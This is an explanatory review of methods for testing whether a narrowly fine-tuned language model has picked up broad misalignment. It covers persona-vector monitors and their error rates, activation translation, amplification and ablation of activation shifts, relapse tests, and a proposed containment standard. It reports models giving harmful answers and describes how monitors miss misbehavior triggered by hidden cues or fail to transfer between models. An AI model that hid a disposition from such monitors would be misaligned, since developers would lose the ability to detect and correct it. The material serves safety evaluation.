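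Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt an "evil" persona vector and tested whether it could be used to detect misalignment. They saved copies of the four models, called checkpoints, every ten training steps, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. For each kind of measurement, they fitted a predictor of the misalignment rate on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets.

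| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Shift along the "evil" vector | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Shift along seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The length of the weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, which is further evidence that a simple summary of the weights is a poor predictor of behavior. Measuring the length separately in each layer reduced the misses to 17.1%. The "evil" vector rarely missed a dangerous checkpoint but flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

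False alarms on that scale would be a serious problem if most fine-tunes were safe. If 50 of every 1,000 were dangerous and the rates in the table carried over, the "evil" vector would catch about 48 of the 50 but also flag about 242 safe fine-tunes, so only one alarm in six would be real. With the seven traits, about 49 alarms would be real and 19 false. The improvement depends partly on which directions are used, since seven random ones missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

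These error rates don't cover misbehavior triggered by hidden cues. Nghiem and colleagues decided which checkpoints were dangerous by asking ordinary questions, so a model that misbehaved only when asked for a Python string would have counted as safe. The monitor also doesn't transfer reliably to new models. It worked well on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but on a Qwen model of the same size it initially missed every dangerous checkpoint, and it still missed 16.4% of them after the researchers refitted it on that model's data.

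A direction taken from another fine-tune can miss the problem. The medical and insecure-code directions that Li and colleagues found in Olmo had a mean cosine of −0.04. If the medical model's shift had a length of 10 and lay entirely along its own direction, its projection onto the insecure-code direction would be only −0.4. A tester using that direction would see almost no change, or even a slight improvement. Ablating the insecure-code direction also made the medical model worse, as described earlier.

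Using several directions, including one from the model under test, is safer. A model with a narrow misbehavior gives bad answers in its own domain, so a tester can derive a direction by contrasting those answers with good ones to the same questions. That direction may mix harm with the domain's content, such as medicine, which is a reason to use it alongside general persona vectors.

If the fine-tuned model shifts further along these directions on unrelated prompts than a harmlessly fine-tuned model does, that suggests a broad disposition, though the evidence is correlational. A shift that is no larger rules out a broad disposition only along the directions tested.

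### Translating activations into text

A tool that turns activations into ordinary language would reduce the need to choose directions in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a tool by training two copies of a language model together. One writes a text description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A closer match to the original implies that the description carried more information. In an automated benchmark, agents using these descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

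The training rewards rebuilding activations accurately, not directly the truth or readability of the descriptions, so a plausible description could still be wrong, and a set of innocent descriptions shouldn't count as a pass. Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations. For containment, the descriptions are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. If descriptions of a medical fine-tune's activations mention recklessness during a conversation about dinner, a tester can extract a direction for recklessness and check whether it affects the answers.

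### Amplifying and ablating the shift

Interventions can show whether a shift actually affects behavior. To amplify it, a tester runs the reference model on an unrelated prompt but replaces its activation with

h_ref(x) + λδ(x)

At λ = 1 this reproduces the fine-tuned model's activation at that layer, and higher values exaggerate the difference. In the example where harmful answers begin at a strength of 0.7 and the fine-tune adds 0.5, λ = 2 would raise the strength to 1.0 and the model would give harmful answers.

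Minder and colleagues tried a version of this by adding the average shift to fine-tuned models as the models answered 20 everyday requests. They used the largest strength at which the text stayed coherent. When asked to write a clean joke, the model trained on risky financial advice asked whether the user wanted to triple their risk to make returns. The cat-loving model's joke featured a "cozy cat coffee". Amplification brings out whatever the fine-tune taught, so a judge has to rate the answers for harm, and the same test has to be run with a harmless fine-tune's shift.

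The control for amplification should be a random vector of the same length (norm), and the control for ablation should be a random subspace with the same number of dimensions (rank).

Even a matched random control may be too easy to beat. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream contains, on average, less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes anything. Minder and colleagues also point out that later layers may almost completely ignore a random direction. In their replacement experiment, they instead used differences between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text, since the model is likely to use such directions. A good control for ablation would match both the rank of the ablated subspace and the amount of ordinary activity removed.

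The choice of what to put in place of the removed component matters as well, since setting a negative component to zero can push a model toward misalignment. Minder and colleagues instead restore the reference model's value:

h′ = P h_ref + (I − P) h_ft

Here P keeps only the part of an activation along the chosen direction. If that part were −2 in the reference model and −1 in the fine-tuned one, this would reset the fine-tuned value to −2, as a test of the fine-tune's effect requires.

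Ablating the persona subspace in an already misaligned model while it generated answers removed only 36% of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment. Ablating a random subspace of the same rank increased misalignment by 1.6%. If the unedited model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, as in Nadaf's main comparison, about 18% of its answers would still be misaligned after the persona subspace was ablated.

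The remaining misalignment may come through other routes, or the ablation may have been incomplete. Nadaf applied it at only three of the model's 48 layers, and later layers could have reintroduced the persona after each one. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of one fine-tune's misalignment by ablating a direction throughout the model, which makes it more plausible that Nadaf's ablation was incomplete. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because they took their direction from a misaligned fine-tune and Nadaf took his from the original model.

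A partial reduction shows that the subspace matters to some harmful answers, and that a monitor watching only that subspace could miss the rest. It does not show that the subspace carries 36% of the misbehavior and other routes carry 64%, because the effects of separate routes need not add up. If either of two routes were enough to produce a harmful answer, ablating one would remove nothing, but if the model needed both, ablating either would remove everything.

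When a model already gives harmless answers to general questions, ablation is most useful inside the training domain. If removing a general misalignment direction stops the bad medical advice, but a matched control ablation does not, the narrow behavior depends on something with broader uses. That would be a warning sign but not a containment failure, because later layers might still confine the direction's effects to medicine.

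Amplifying the model's shift on unrelated prompts gives the clearer result. The model fails if this produces harmful answers at strengths where the controls stay harmless, because fine-tuning has then left a broad disposition that is too weak to show without amplification. If the answers become incoherent before any are harmful, the shift on those prompts probably contains no such disposition.

### Testing for relapse

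A disposition that doesn't show up in current answers may still be easy to bring back. A tester can check for this by injecting a small amount of a misalignment direction, adding a cue, or briefly retraining the model.

Any model may misbehave at a high enough injected dose, as Nadaf's untouched model did, so the test should check whether the fine-tuned model misbehaves at a smaller dose than a harmlessly fine-tuned one. It should use the same fixed threshold for misbehavior for both models. If it instead measured each model from its own starting point, a model that began halfway to misalignment could seem as resistant as one that began at zero. Nadaf's dose test showed that an edited model relapsed as easily as the unedited one, which a single measurement without an injected dose might have missed.

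When Nadaf also gave this edited model a prompt resembling an inoculation prompt, the model's preference for misaligned answers rose past Nadaf's threshold for relapse. The test covered only one dose, and no judge rated free-form answers, so the evidence is limited. It does suggest combining cues with small doses, because a cue and a dose that are each too weak alone might bring out the misbehavior together. For cues, testers could start with prompts whose activations resemble those of the training examples, since Kwon and colleagues found that this similarity predicts which prompts bring back suppressed behavior.

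Brief retraining is the most demanding check. The tester continues training on the narrow data, or on ordinary harmless data, and records how soon broad misbehavior appears. The narrow models of Soligo and colleagues would fail the test on narrow data, because they became broadly misaligned after the penalty was removed. Retraining on harmless data better shows whether containment could fail by accident, since customers often fine-tune models further for their own purposes.

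Sampling answers at each checkpoint is a safer way to follow the retraining than using the seven-trait monitor, though it may take more compute. In 24 runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues found that the monitor's alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the misbehavior, and it came earlier in only four. The monitor also failed when training began from a model that was already misaligned. It could therefore fail in a relapse test, which begins from a model that has already learned a narrow misbehavior.

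Failing after a small dose or a cue suggests that the misbehavior was available all along and only suppressed. A model that fails after retraining may have been contained beforehand, but its containment was fragile. A pass is the strongest evidence of containment that any of the four tests provides, though it covers only the doses, cues and amounts of retraining that the tester tried.

### A standard for containment

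These tests can be combined with the output tests into a standard. The developer would fix every threshold in advance and put a matched harmless fine-tune through the same procedure. The model would have to meet six conditions:

1. It shows the trained misbehavior in its own domain at or above a stated rate.
2. On unrelated prompts, its rate of harmful answers exceeds the harmless fine-tune's by no more than a stated tolerance. The prompts include likely cues and requests close to the training data.
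3. On the same prompts, its activations shift no further along several misalignment directions than the harmless fine-tune's do, within a tolerance.
4. Amplifying its shift on those prompts produces no more harm than amplifying the harmless fine-tune's shift, at any strength that leaves answers coherent.
5. It takes at least as large an injected dose to make it misbehave as it takes for the harmless fine-tune, with and without cues.
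6. It still meets the second condition after a stated amount of further training.

The list omits the overall size of the activation shift because harmless training can also produce a large shift. Measuring the size first is still worthwhile because it helps a tester decide which layers and prompts to examine.

The conditions are not equally important. A model that fails the second is not contained, whatever its activations look like. One that meets the second but fails the third warrants further testing, and one that fails the fourth or fifth probably has a broad disposition that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The sixth concerns how long containment lasts, so a developer who plans no further training could reasonably report it separately.

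Minder, Nghiem, Nadaf, Soligo and their respective colleagues each ran some of the tests in this standard, but none combined all four with cued output tests on a single model. Nadaf and colleagues came closest, with ablation, injection and a relapse test that included a cue, but they started from broadly misaligned models and never had one that kept its narrow misbehavior while losing the broad kind. Soligo and colleagues did train such models, and tested them by scaling up their weights and retraining them. Those models would be the natural place to try the full standard, starting with cues from the medical data and injecting a persona vector at low strength.
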